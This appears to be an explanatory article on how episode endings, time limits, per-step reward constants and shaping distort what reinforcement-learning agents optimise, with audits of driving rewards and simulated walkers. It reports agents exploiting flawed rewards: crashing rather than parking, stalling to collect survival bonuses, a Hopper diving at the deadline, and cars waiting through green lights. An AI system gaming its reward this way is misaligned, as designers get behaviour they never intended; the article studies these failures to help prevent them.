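# How Episode Endings and Time Limits Distort the Reward in Reinforcement and Imitation Learning

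## How episodes end, and how the ending becomes part of the reward

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. Engineers use it to teach simulated robots to walk and language models to solve mathematics problems. In imitation learning, a related approach, the program learns from recordings of an expert, and several methods turn those recordings into a reward and train on it in the same way. Training usually consists of separate attempts, and a rule ends each one, such as when the robot falls, the answer is complete, or time runs out. Because the program earns and loses nothing after that point, the rule can make it worthwhile to fail early, to prolong an attempt for its own sake, or to delay finishing the task, even if the designer wrote none of this into the reward.

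### Agent, reward and return

The learner is the *agent*, and everything it interacts with is its *environment*. At each step, the agent observes the current *state* and chooses an *action*, then receives the next state and a *reward*, which is a single number. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to choose actions. In the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* of their standard textbook, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto give the example of a robot that has to learn to escape a maze from its reward, without being told which way to turn. The robot receives −1 for every step before it escapes, which encourages it to escape as quickly as possible.

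An *episode* is one run from a starting state to an end, and a *trajectory*, or rollout, is the record of the states, actions and rewards along the way. What the agent learns to maximise is the *return*, the sum of the rewards from a given step on:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The *discount factor* γ is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. In an example from Kevin Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), γ is 0.99, so a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it comes 15 steps later and 0.84 if it comes 17 steps later. Discounting also keeps endless sums finite. A reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − γ), or 100 when γ = 0.99.

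The *value* of a state is the return that the agent can expect from there under its current policy. The agent does not know this figure and has to estimate it. One way is to play many episodes to the end and average the returns. A quicker way is *bootstrapping*: take one step, note the reward r, and let the current estimate V for the next state s′ stand in for everything that would follow. The algorithm then moves its estimate for the present state towards the target

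r + γV(s′)

This works as long as there is a next state with a sensible estimate. When an episode ends, someone has to decide what to use for that estimate.

### What comes after the end

The reward after an episode ends is usually taken to be zero. Sutton and Barto model the end as entry into an *absorbing state*, which leads only to itself and always gives zero reward. An episode with rewards 1, 1, 1 becomes 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 and so on. The sum is the same, so one formula covers both tasks that end and tasks that go on indefinitely.

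Counting the reward as zero forever after an episode ends doesn't change the total for a finished episode. But it matters when the agent can influence when the episode ends, because zero can be better or worse than the rewards for continuing. In the maze, where each step gives a reward of −1, zero is the best reward available, so the agent hurries to finish. If each step gave +1 instead, finishing would be the worst outcome.

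Pole-balancing, another of Sutton and Barto's examples, shows how the handling of endings can change what an agent learns. A cart has to keep a hinged pole upright, and the agent may receive +1 for each step without a failure. The fall carries no penalty, but the agent loses the rewards it would have collected afterward. The designer could instead give −1 for a fall and zero otherwise, reset the pole, and let one long discounted run continue. The agent would again learn to balance. But if the designer keeps the −1, ends the episode at the fall and drops the discounting, every episode that ends in a fall returns −1, whether it lasts five steps or five hundred, and the agent has no reason to delay the fall. In a related exercise from the same chapter, a maze robot receives +1 for escaping and zero at all other times, without discounting, and shows no improvement. Its return is 1 whenever it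 gets out, so it has no reason to escape sooner.

### Termination and truncation

Escaping a maze and dropping a pole are endings that belong to the task. Many endings do not. A simulated robot that never falls would keep a computer busy for ever, so engineers cut the episode off after some number of steps. Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Gymnasium*, the paper that describes a widely used open-source interface between agents and environments, keep the two cases apart. *Termination* depends on the state that the agent has reached, typically success or failure. *Truncation* comes from outside, and the episode could have gone on. No rewards follow a termination, so the next state counts for zero. Rewards would have followed a truncation, so the learner should use its estimate of them:

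- after termination, target = r
- after truncation, target = r + γV(s′)

In the pole example, with +1 per step, γ = 0.99 and an agent that can balance indefinitely, every upright state is worth 100. When a time limit cuts the episode, the correct target for the last step is 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100. If the program treats the cut as a termination, the target is 1. The same upright pole can then have either target, depending on a clock that the agent cannot see, and bootstrapping carries the error back into the estimates for earlier states. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls the distinction between time-limit cuts and terminations the most consequential implementation detail. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the opposite error, bootstrapping past a genuine termination, teaches the program fake continuation values, which count rewards from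 after the episode has ended.

The designer partly decides whether a limit belongs to the task. Towers and colleagues describe a race over a fixed number of laps. If the finish is a termination, the agent can take the last corner at a speed that would cause a crash just beyond the line, because nothing beyond the line counts. If the finish is a truncation, the agent drives as though the race will continue and gives up some speed for safety. Termination is therefore the better choice for the fastest possible laps, and truncation is better for training a car that can keep driving.

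When the time limit is part of the task, the agent's observations must include the time remaining, according to *Handling Time Limits*, a page in the Farama Foundation's Gymnasium documentation. Otherwise, two situations that look identical to the agent can have different values. When the limit is not part of the task, the learner should bootstrap at the point where the episode is cut off, which is called partial-episode bootstrapping.

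For years the standard software made this easy to get wrong. OpenAI's Gym, the predecessor of Gymnasium, returned a single flag, `done`, for both kinds of ending, and put the reason in a side entry that many programmers did not know about. The *v0.25.0 Release notes* from the Farama Foundation, the nonprofit that maintains Gymnasium, stated that a majority of deep reinforcement learning implementations were incorrect because of this. The foundation also found that only one of the top four Google results for "DQN tutorial" in July 2022 handled the two endings correctly (DQN, or deep Q-network, is a popular algorithm for learning values). Since version 0.26, the interface has reported `terminated` and `truncated` as separate flags. The foundation's October 2023 post, *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API*, explains that the developers rejected less disruptive fixes, such as a `done` flag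 with extra information inside it, because old programs would have ignored the new information and kept running without an error message, so nobody would have had a reason to fix them.

Even with two flags, a program can bootstrap from the wrong state. Training programs store many episodes end to end in one block of memory, so the entry after a truncated step belongs to the next episode, as Zehnder (2026) notes in *rl-triton*, a software library for these calculations. A program that reads V(s′) from that entry bootstraps from the next episode's starting state. The programmer has to supply the value of the state in which the old episode stopped.

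### Adding a constant to every step

Accurate value estimates leave open whether the return ranks behaviours in the right order. Suppose a designer adds a constant c to the reward of every step. An episode of N steps then gains

c + γc + … + γᴺ⁻¹c = c(1 − γᴺ)/(1 − γ)

or simply Nc without discounting. If every behaviour leads to the same N, every return moves by the same amount and the ranking stays as it was. The same holds for tasks that never end, where every return moves by c/(1 − γ). If N can vary, a positive c favours long episodes and a negative c favours short ones. At γ = 0.99 an episode of 10 steps gains 9.6c, one of 100 steps gains 63.4c, and one that never ends gains 100c.

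*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) calls a task *variable-horizon* if trajectories of different lengths are possible from at least one state. Tasks that end when the agent reaches a goal typically qualify. In the paper's example, an agent in a grid world receives a reward of −1 per step until it reaches the goal. If the reward is shifted to +1 per step, every optimal policy avoids the goal.

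Such constants can also enter the reward unnoticed. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces one to a common type of algorithm that rewards the agent for keeping its choices varied. The formula for that bonus contains a fixed amount per decision. Under ordinary discounting, this amount shifts every policy's total reward equally, so it cannot affect the outcome. When it accrues only while the episode continues, it becomes a penalty for continuing, which the agent can reduce by ending the episode sooner.

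Discounting by itself has a similar effect when the episode ends as soon as the agent succeeds, because the discounted return then favours early success over probable success. At γ = 0.99, an 80% chance of succeeding on the tenth step is worth 0.73, while certain success on the hundredth is worth 0.37. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proves that γ does not affect the ranking of policies if every episode runs to the same fixed step and the only reward is a 1 or a 0 at that step, because γ then shrinks every success equally.

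In language model training, the agent nearly always controls the episode length. The episode is the response, which ends when the model emits an end-of-text marker or reaches a maximum length. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* that nearly all training frameworks for these models set γ = 1, so a single reward at the end counts the same regardless of the answer's length. A lower γ would favor short answers.

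### A goal, a pit and a long walk

A small example shows these effects together. An agent can walk to a goal 10 steps away, which gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. It can step into a pit one step away, which gives a reward of 0 and also ends the episode. Or it can wander until the episode ends at step 100. There is no discounting, and the designer adds c to the reward at every step.

| Behaviour | Steps | Return | c = −0.2 | c = 0 | c = +0.2 |
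|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the goal | 10 | 1 + 10c | −1 | 1 | 3 |
| Step into the pit | 1 | c | −0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Wander | 100 | 100c | −20 | 0 | 20 |

With c = 0 the goal comes out on top, as the designer intended. It beats the pit as long as 1 + 10c is greater than c, which means c above −1/9. It beats wandering as long as 1 + 10c is greater than 100c, which means c below 1/90. Outside that window, better training only makes the agent more reliable at the wrong thing. At c = −0.2 it prefers the pit, and at c = +0.2 it wanders. ("Prefers" is shorthand here: training pushes an agent towards whatever has the highest return.)

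A negative c creates a *termination bias*, an incentive to end the episode soon, whatever the task. A positive c creates a *survival bias*, an incentive to prolong it. *Stalling* is the behaviour that results when a survival bias outweighs the goal. Here that happens above 1/90, where the agent avoids both the pit and the goal. Either bias can be harmless. Between −1/9 and 0, the penalty per step gives the agent a reason to take the short route, which is the purpose of the −1 in the maze. Between 0 and 1/90, the bonus gives it an extra reason to avoid the pit, and it still walks to the goal. The penalty can be ten times as large as the bonus before the agent's behaviour goes wrong, because entering the pit saves the agent only nine steps of penalty, while wandering earns it ninety extra steps of bonus.

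If the absorbing state also gives a reward of c per step up to step 100, reaching the goal returns 1 + 10c + 90c = 1 + 100c. Falling into the pit returns c + 99c = 100c, and wandering still returns 100c. The goal is now best by exactly 1, whatever the value of c. Only the reward after the episode ends has changed. Some imitation-learning methods similarly learn a reward for the absorbing state instead of fixing it at zero.

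Handling truncation correctly would not have had this effect. Suppose the learner treats the hundred-step limit as a truncation and bootstraps there, with γ = 0.99 and zero value after the goal and the pit. It then values wandering as if it never ended, at 100c instead of the 63.4c it would assign if the limit were a hard stop. The largest bonus at which reaching the goal is still better than wandering falls from about 0.017 to about 0.010. The survival bias is therefore stronger, even though the value estimates are correct.

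*SCoCaT* (Arora, Marsal I Castan and colleagues, 2026) reports stalling in spacecraft docking. The researchers studied a training method that discourages safety violations by multiplying all later rewards by a factor below 1 after each violation, as if the episode had ended with some probability. They prove that if hovering just outside the docking corridor earns a positive reward at every step, and entering it ends the episode at zero, then hovering is a local optimum, because docking forfeits all the later rewards. With a small satellite, the method produced an agent that entered the corridor in 3.7% of episodes and never completed the task. After the researchers added a separate signal for being in the docked position, which the safety mechanism could not shrink, completion rose to 79.4%, though compliance with the safety limits was slightly lower (0.945 against 0.971).

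The experiment is a less pure case than the proof because being docked earned a reward, and the episode ended only after the satellite had held its position for 100 steps. Most of the effect therefore came from the reduction in expected future reward. By the team's calculation, if each step inside the corridor has a 30% chance of ending the episode, the reward per step there must be more than forty times the reward per step outside before docking is worthwhile.

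### The ending as a clue

In all these cases the ending changes which behaviour is optimal. It can also give the learner information about the task, which matters most when the learner has to infer the reward because no designer has supplied one. The documentation of imitation, an open-source library of imitation-learning and reward-learning algorithms, warns about two popular test tasks. In CartPole, a version of pole-balancing, the episode ends on failure. In MountainCar, where a car has to reach the top of a hill, it ends on success. A learner can solve either task by inferring only the sign of the reward, because any positive constant per step is enough for CartPole and any negative one is enough for MountainCar. The ending rule supplies the rest, so a good score on these tasks is weak evidence that an algorithm can infer what people want.

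Other ending rules reveal much less. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) trained a simulated lander under a supervisor who triggered an emergency stop if it descended too quickly near the ground. An agent can avoid the stop by landing well or by staying away from the ground, and a method that optimised only for avoiding the stop learned to stay away.

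Episode endings can still leak information after the incentive they create has been corrected. In the example of the goal and the pit, giving the agent c after the end removes the bias, but a learner that can see when episodes stop can still use that as a clue. The imitation documentation raises the same objection to a published correction for bias in imitation learning, saying that it only lets every algorithm exploit the leak equally well. Its developers recommend testing such algorithms on fixed-length episodes, where the agent's behaviour cannot affect when the episode ends. They acknowledge that this gives up a benefit of early endings, which tend to speed up training by sparing the agent practice in states where the outcome is already settled.

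## Driving rewards under which a crash can beat standing still

A simulated self-driving car starts somewhere in a town, and the episode usually ends when it arrives, hits something or runs out of time. If each step carries a penalty, the car can lose fewer points by crashing than by standing still, as with the pit in the earlier example. A parked car collects the step penalty until the time limit, while a car that crashes collects it only until the crash, plus any collision penalty the designer has set. At 0.1 per step, a car that stays parked for 500 steps loses 50 points. If the collision penalty is 10, a car that crashes on its first step loses almost 40 fewer.

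Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, looked for this and other faults in published reward functions. They reviewed 19 publications, including every paper on reinforcement learning for driving that they had found at the leading robotics and machine-learning venues. They studied ten of these in detail, mostly by writing to the authors. They worked out the reward each function would give for a few imagined drives, rather than training agents.

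### Crash, park or arrive

People find it hard to put a number on a drive but easy to compare two, so the audit tests preference orderings. If people agree that drive A is worse than drive B, A should have the lower return. Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. They presumed that any appropriate group of stakeholders would choose the parked car. They could calculate the returns for nine of the ten reward functions (in the tenth task, collisions appeared to be impossible), and the crash had the higher return under seven of them.

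One of the seven comes from a 2019 paper by Chen, Yuan and Tomizuka, who trained a car to get through a roundabout. Every tenth of a second, the car earns its speed in metres per second, up to a best value of 5, and loses 0.1 as an incentive to hurry. A collision costs 10 and leaving the lane costs 1. The time limit is 50 seconds, or 500 steps. Knox and colleagues assumed a route of 125 metres at 5 metres per second, which takes 250 steps, and a crash that also takes the car out of its lane:

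- arrive: 250 × (5 − 0.1) = 1,225
- crash halfway: 125 × (5 − 0.1) − 10 − 1 = 601.5
- stay parked: 500 × (−0.1) = −50

Most of the gap between crashing and parking comes from the speed reward. With it, the collision penalty would have to rise from 10 to more than 661.5 before the parked car got the higher return. But the time penalty alone also produces the wrong order, because it favors the shortest episode, however it ends. Without the speed reward, the crash returns −23.5 and the parked car still gets −50. Arriving returns −25, slightly worse than crashing halfway, and a crash on the first step would return about −11.

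These sums leave out discounting, which the audit treats as part of the training method rather than the task. Chen's team trained with γ = 0.99, applied every 0.4 seconds. With that discount, the return is roughly 520 for the crash and about −29 for parking, so crashing still scores higher.

The table compares this reward with three others from the audit. They come from Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2017), who introduced the driving simulator CARLA; Wang and colleagues (2020); and Isele and colleagues (2018), who trained a car to cross intersections.

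| Reward function | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dosovitskiy and colleagues | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Chen, Yuan and Tomizuka | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Wang and colleagues | 174.8 | −3,711.2 | 549.6 |
| Isele and colleagues | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |

In the Wang reward, a longer time limit increases both the penalty and the reward for standing still. About once per second, the car makes a decision, loses points for missing its target speed, and can gain up to 7.5 for keeping its distance from other vehicles. A car that stands still for the full 360 seconds loses about 6,000 points on speed and gains 2,700 for distance. Smaller penalties bring the total to −3,711. Without the speed term, standing still would have returned about 2,290, far more than a successful trip, which lasts only 60 seconds and so earns less for distance.

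The figures depend on assumptions about speeds and route lengths, which Knox and colleagues state and don't expect to change the results qualitatively. Two of the seven failures are weaker evidence than the rest because one task was a racing game and the other was motorway driving with a minimum speed of 40 km/h, so the "parked" car had to be one that its owner chose not to send out.

In all nine reward functions, arriving scores highest, so a perfect driver would have no reason to crash. Wrongly ranking a crash above standing still matters when the car cannot yet drive safely, because it then scores higher by driving badly than by staying put.

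### The crash rate at which driving still pays

The two reward functions that put the crash last can still be too tolerant of risk. To measure this, Knox and colleagues used the *indifference point*, the probability p of arriving safely at which setting off and staying parked have the same expected return:

G(park) = p × G(arrive) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

For the Isele reward, p = (−1 + 10.1)/(0.8 + 10.1) = 0.835, so driving scores better than parking as long as the car crashes on fewer than about one crossing in six. To compare this with human drivers, the audit converts p into distance. At the indifference point, the car completes p/(1 − p) = 5.06 successful trips for each crash, and the trip with the crash adds half a route. Each crossing is about 20 metres long, so the car drives (5.06 + 0.5) × 0.02 = 0.11 km per collision.

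The human figures are estimates of police-reported collisions among US drivers. The audit used drivers aged 50 to 60, who have the fewest collisions per kilometre, drivers aged 16 to 17, who have the most, and a hypothetical drunk driver of 16 or 17, whose risk it estimated at 37 times that of a sober driver the same age. None of the nine reward functions required safer driving than the drunk teenager's. The strictest, from a 2019 system called LeTS-Drive, broke even with standing still at about 1 km per collision. The audit estimated that it would rate a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenager no worse than one that stood still. Those ratios imply roughly 2,000 km per collision for the drunk teenager and 75,000 km for the sober one. Police reports miss minor bumps that a simulator counts, so the human drivers look somewhat safer than they are, but this is very unlikely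 to account for a factor of 2,000.

The time limit affects the result as much as the penalties do. Isele's team used a 20-second limit when the car had a clear view and 60 seconds when something blocked it. With the other figures unchanged, the longer limit lowers the return for parking from −1 to −3, and p falls to 0.65. Crossing then beats parking unless the car crashes on more than about one crossing in three. With a limit above 202 seconds, even a certain crash would beat parking under the same reward function. Discounting can prevent this, because at γ = 0.99 per step, a penalty of 0.01 per step adds up to at most 1, however long the car waits.

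A reader therefore needs the termination rule, the time limit and the discount factor to know what a reward function encourages. Only one of the ten papers thoroughly described its reward function, discount factor, termination conditions and step length. Knox and colleagues got the missing details of the other nine from their authors, though one author no longer knew how long a step lasted in simulated time. They could rarely find out whether the learning program treated a time-out as a termination or a truncation, but they thought most programs probably handled it correctly. They suspected, but did not test, that papers with missing details tend to have more faults in their rewards.

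### Extra reward for progress

A car rewarded only on arrival may take a very long time to arrive by chance, so designers add rewards for behaviour that usually leads to success, such as staying near the middle of the lane. This is called *reward shaping*. The audit found it in 13 of the 19 publications, including eight of the ten it studied closely. None of those eight separated the shaping from the reward for the task itself or discussed whether the shaping could change which behaviour is best.

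In a 1998 experiment quoted in University of Toronto lecture slides, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The cyclist rode in circles near the start, collecting the reward on each lap.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, which might measure how close the state is to the goal. A move from s to s′ then earns the extra reward

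F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Moving to a better state earns a bonus, and moving back costs about as much. Over three steps, with each F discounted in the usual way, the sum is

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

Each potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancels. After N steps, what remains is

γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The agent cannot influence Φ(s₀), because it has not acted yet. If the task never ends and γ is below 1, the other term shrinks to zero. Shaping then changes every policy's return from a given start by the same amount, so the best policy stays the same. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that, without further assumptions about the task, any other added reward may change which policy is best, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive constant or adding a constant.

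Potential-based shaping helps by giving the learner a head start. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2003) that a learner with this shaping makes the same updates as an unshaped learner with Φ added to its initial value estimates.

### When the episode ends somewhere with a potential

In an episode that stops after N steps, γᴺΦ(s_N) does not vanish, and the agent's actions help determine both N and the final state. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that each transition subtracts the potential that the previous one added, but no transition follows the last one, so the agent keeps the bonus for the state where it stopped.

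Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two endings, each one step from a state with zero potential. The first ending gives a reward of 0 and has a potential of 1,000. The second gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. Without shaping, the agent should choose the second. With shaping, the return is 1,000γ for the first and 100 + 10γ for the second, so the first has the higher return whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1. At γ = 0.99, the returns are 990 and 109.9.

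Setting Φ to zero in the state where an episode stops corrects this, and the endings in the example are then worth 0 and 100 again. Grześ earlier proposed setting the last shaping reward F to zero instead, but this only moves the problem back one step, since the agent keeps the potential of the state before the end.

Grześ also applies the rule to episodes cut off by a step limit. This is correct if the learner counts no reward after the cut, but if it bootstraps there, the ordinary potential should stay. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that shaping lowers each state's value by its potential Φ, so the learner's estimate at the cut already subtracts the potential. If Φ were also set to zero there, the estimate would subtract a bonus the agent never received.

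The correction can be hard to apply to an existing driving reward, as the original CARLA reward shows. Its five terms are changes in distance along the route, speed, damage, overlap with the pavement, and overlap with the other lane. Without discounting, they telescope, and the return depends only on the state in which the episode ends. A car that crashes halfway along a one-kilometre route keeps 500 points for distance. Suppose the designer treats distance and speed as shaping and sets their potential to zero at the end of the episode. The crash then returns about −2 and parking returns 0, so crashing correctly ranks below parking. But arriving also returns 0 because the reward has no separate term for reaching the destination, so the designer would have to add one.

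A time penalty has a similar problem. With γ = 0.99 and a potential of 10 in every state, F is 9.9 − 10 = −0.1 per step, the same as the penalty in Chen's reward. Grześ's rule makes F equal −10 on the final step, which is the discounted sum of −0.1 per step for ever. Ending the episode early, whether by crashing or arriving, then doesn't reduce the total discounted penalty, so the penalty no longer favours a faster trip.

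### The case for lenient penalties

Designers have practical reasons to accept some distortion. Setting the final potential to zero removes much of the help that shaping gives when rewards are rare, according to *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023). If the agent is rewarded only for reaching the goal, every episode that misses it has the same return, whether the agent nearly got there or went nowhere. The paper's method therefore keeps non-zero potentials at the end, which speeds up learning but loses the guarantee.

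Small collision penalties can be defended in a similar way. A beginner crashes often, and if each crash carries a very large penalty, it may correctly learn not to drive at all, and then never improve. Knox and colleagues acknowledge the problem but do not think the task's reward should depend on how well the car currently drives. They suggest starting from a policy that can drive reasonably well, or raising the collision penalty gradually to its proper level during training.

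All eight teams that described their design process to the auditors adjusted the reward by trial and error until the car drove satisfactorily. This method catches obvious failures, but it fits the reward to one algorithm and one length of training. A collision penalty that works early in training may be far too low once the car has learned to drive.

### Driving rewards since the audit

The correction for episode endings is now standard in research on reward shaping. For example, *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) requires only that the potential function Φ be zero at terminal states when episodes are finite.

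*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that driving rewards were still often poorly formulated and lacked standardisation, and called for a framework to validate them. *Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2024) proposes formal verification before training, to check, among other things, that other rewards cannot compensate for a loss of safety. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) uses the audit's three drives as an example, with returns of 10 for success, 0 for idling and −50 for a crash. These returns rank the three outcomes correctly, but driving still has a higher expected return than idling until the risk of a crash reaches one in six.

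*Dreaming Across Towns* (Khanzada and Kwon, 2026) subtracts 500 for a collision and adds 200 for reaching the goal. It also ends the episode after ten seconds of low speed, which limits the penalty a parked car can accumulate. If the speed penalties over those ten seconds are small compared with 500, parking scores better than crashing. Counting only the collision and goal terms, driving has a higher expected return than parking as long as the car crashes on fewer than about 29% of its trips.

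*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving* (2025) sets a penalty of 3.5 for unnecessary idling and a base penalty of 5 for a collision. If the idling penalty applies at every step, two steps of idling add up to a larger penalty than the base penalty for a crash. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026), agents receive 0.25 for each waypoint, and the size of the collision penalty varies at random between agents. For an agent in the middle of the range, the penalty for hitting another vehicle at 10 metres per second is 1, equal to the reward for four waypoints. The leniency is deliberate because the researchers want traffic that includes many kinds of driver.

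Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) cite the audit in *CaRL* and give the clearest argument for using a reward that fails its test. Their reward gives up to 100 points, in proportion to how much of the route the car completes. A collision ends the episode and deducts 1 point, so a car that crashes halfway gets about 49, while a car that never moves gets 0. They keep the penalty this small so that an agent early in training does not lose points by starting to drive. A capable driver still has reason to avoid crashing, because it would lose the points for the rest of the route. They also leave out a time penalty, because discounting already favours arriving sooner.

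CaRL compares this simpler reward with the one from Roach, an earlier system that rewards the car at every step for matching a target speed. At a red light the target is zero, so waiting there earns the full reward. Some Roach agents learned to stay stopped when the light turned green and wait for the next red, since driving on would have risked a collision. The better reward depended on the number of samples in each training update. On a driving score from 0 to 100, which combines distance covered with penalties for infractions, the simpler reward got 21 against Roach's 34 with 256 samples. With 1,024 samples, it got 38 and Roach's got 2. After much longer training and other changes, the final CaRL agent scored 64 and hit far fewer vehicles and pedestrians than Roach, although the reward was only one of several differences between them.

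The weakness of the design appeared in nuPlan, a second simulator, where every run lasts 15 seconds unless the car crashes or leaves the road. A car that finished its route early lost no reward if it then crashed, and the agents drove aggressively. In response, Jaeger and colleagues gave up to 60 of the 100 points for time survived and up to 40 for distance. A car that stands still now gets 60, and one that crashes halfway through both the route and the time gets about 50. Standing still therefore scores higher than this crash, as the audit requires. Driving would still score better on average than not moving, even if the car crashed this way on three trips out of four.

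## Simulated walkers, time limits and the bonus for staying upright

Much like the car, a simulated robot learning to walk can stand still safely or move and risk a fall. For years, researchers have compared learning algorithms on a small set of these robots, which run in physics simulators such as MuJoCo and PyBullet. They include the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged Walker2D, the four-legged Ant and the Humanoid. The usual reward increases with forward speed, decreases with effort and includes an *alive bonus*, a fixed amount for each step on which the robot has not fallen. The episode ends when the robot falls or when the software stops it, normally after 1,000 steps.

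In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2018) studied how that last rule affects learning. They argue that the agent should see the remaining time when the limit is part of the task, and that it should bootstrap at the limit when the limit only lets training restart from fresh positions. The Gymnasium documentation now gives both rules. They found that researchers, including the designers of the popular benchmarks, had largely overlooked the question.

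### When the deadline is real

The simplest example in the paper is the Last Moment problem. An agent starts in state A, where it can stay for no reward or jump to state B for a reward of 1. It cannot leave B, and every further step there gives a reward of −1. In a ten-step episode, jumping on the first step gives a total reward of 1 − 9 = −8, while jumping on the last step gives 1. But A looks the same on every step, so an agent that cannot observe the time cannot learn to wait nine steps and then jump. The best it can do is stay in A for a total reward of 0.

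Value estimates can also be corrupted when the agent can't observe how much time is left. In a second example, an agent starts in a random cell of a grid with a goal worth 50 in one corner and a goal worth 20 in the opposite one. Each move gives a reward of -1, staying put gives 0, and the episode ends after three steps or at a goal. Pardo and colleagues trained the agent with Q-learning, which keeps a table of the estimated return for each action in each cell and updates it by bootstrapping. With a separate table for each time step, the agent learned to walk to the closest goal if it had time to get there, and otherwise to stay put. With a single table for all time steps, it always headed for the closest goal, and lost reward on the moves even when it could not arrive in time.

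The error starts near the goals and spreads outwards. A cell next to the larger goal is worth 49, which is correct. From a cell two moves away, a step towards the goal is the last of the episode a third of the time, and the update then records only the −1. In the other two thirds it bootstraps from the next cell. The estimate settles at

−1 + ⅔ × 0.99 × 49 ≈ 31

The same formula gives about 20 for a cell three moves away and 12 for one four moves away. An agent can't make four moves in three steps, so the correct value for the second cell is 0, which the agent gets by staying put. Methods that average complete returns avoid this error because they never bootstrap, but they still fail the Last Moment problem if the agent can't observe the time remaining.

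In a third example, a car sits in slow traffic, nine slots from its exit. Staying in the queue moves it forward with a probability of 50% per step. Overtaking works 80% of the time but causes a crash 10% of the time. The only reward is 1 for reaching the exit. With unlimited time, staying in the queue always gets the car there eventually, while overtaking at every step gets it there in (8/9)⁹, or about 35%, of attempts. With little time left, overtaking may be the only way to get there in time. An agent that could see how much time was left learned to weigh it against the remaining distance. Agents that could not see it learned a fixed mix of the two actions for each position, and the mix varied from one training run to the next.

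The next experiments used 19 standard control tasks, most of them with simulated robots. They compared proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used training algorithm, with and without the remaining time as an extra input. At γ = 0.99, the two versions often performed equally well at first, but on Walker2D and Humanoid the one without the time input later stopped improving. The missing input hardly matters while the robot walks poorly, because it falls long before the limit. Once it walks well, it often reaches the limit and gets different returns from situations that look the same. These differences are larger with γ = 1, where training without the time input often failed badly.

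Giving the agents the remaining time as an input also changed how the robots moved. Under a 300-step limit, the time-aware Hopper hopped along and then dived forward just before the end to gain some distance. The episode ended before the fall that would have followed could reduce its reward. Pardo and colleagues call this a "photo finish". Without the time input and with γ = 1, the Hopper instead learned to hold its position and collect the alive bonus.

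### When the limit exists only for training

A robot that has to keep walking needs the opposite treatment. As with the balanced pole, a robot that earns 1 per step at γ = 0.99 and never falls has a value of 100, but a timeout treated as a termination sets the last target to 1. How far this pulls down the other estimates depends on the limit and the discount. Suppose every upright moment looks the same to the agent and the limit is 300 steps. One target in 300 is then 1, and the rest are 1 + 0.99V, so the estimate settles where

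V = 1 + 0.99 × (299/300) × V

which is about 75. With a limit of 1,000 steps it settles at about 91. But at γ = 0.999, where the correct value is 1,000, the same 1,000-step limit brings it down to about 500.

A long limit and a low γ can therefore hide the mistake. Pardo and colleagues give both as reasons why faulty programs often work fairly well, along with observations that reveal the elapsed time, such as the distance travelled. The agent chooses by comparing values, so an error of the same size everywhere would do little harm. But this error affects the robots that survive, since a robot that falls at step 50 never reaches the limit.

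Partial-episode bootstrapping corrects this. On the grid with two goals, it led the agent to walk to the goal worth 50 from every cell, although no training episode lasted longer than three steps. Each short episode covers part of the route, and bootstrapping connects the parts. With this correction, a cell seven moves from the larger goal is worth about 40, so walking there is better than stepping into the adjacent smaller goal, which is worth 19.

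On Hopper, an agent trained this way on short episodes learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours of simulated time. (The paper gives the length of the training episodes as 200 steps in its introduction and 300 in its account of the experiment.) It scored well above standard PPO, even when standard PPO trained on episodes of 1,000 steps. In another task, a ball had to push a cube to one target after another. Training episodes lasted 50 steps, usually enough for one target, and test episodes lasted 1,000. The bootstrapping agent reached far more targets than standard PPO.

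The method depends on how accurate the agent's estimate is at the point where the episode is cut off. If every episode starts from the same position and stops early, the agent may never visit later situations, so its estimates for them are guesses. Pardo and colleagues therefore recommend starting episodes from varied positions.

Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020), in *Learning to Locomote*, checked the result with a different algorithm, TD3, and a different simulator, PyBullet. Bootstrapping at the time limit helped most on Ant and HalfCheetah, which reach the limit more readily than the other robots. HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, has no rule that ends an episode after a fall, so all its episodes end at the limit.

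### Old timeouts in a replay buffer

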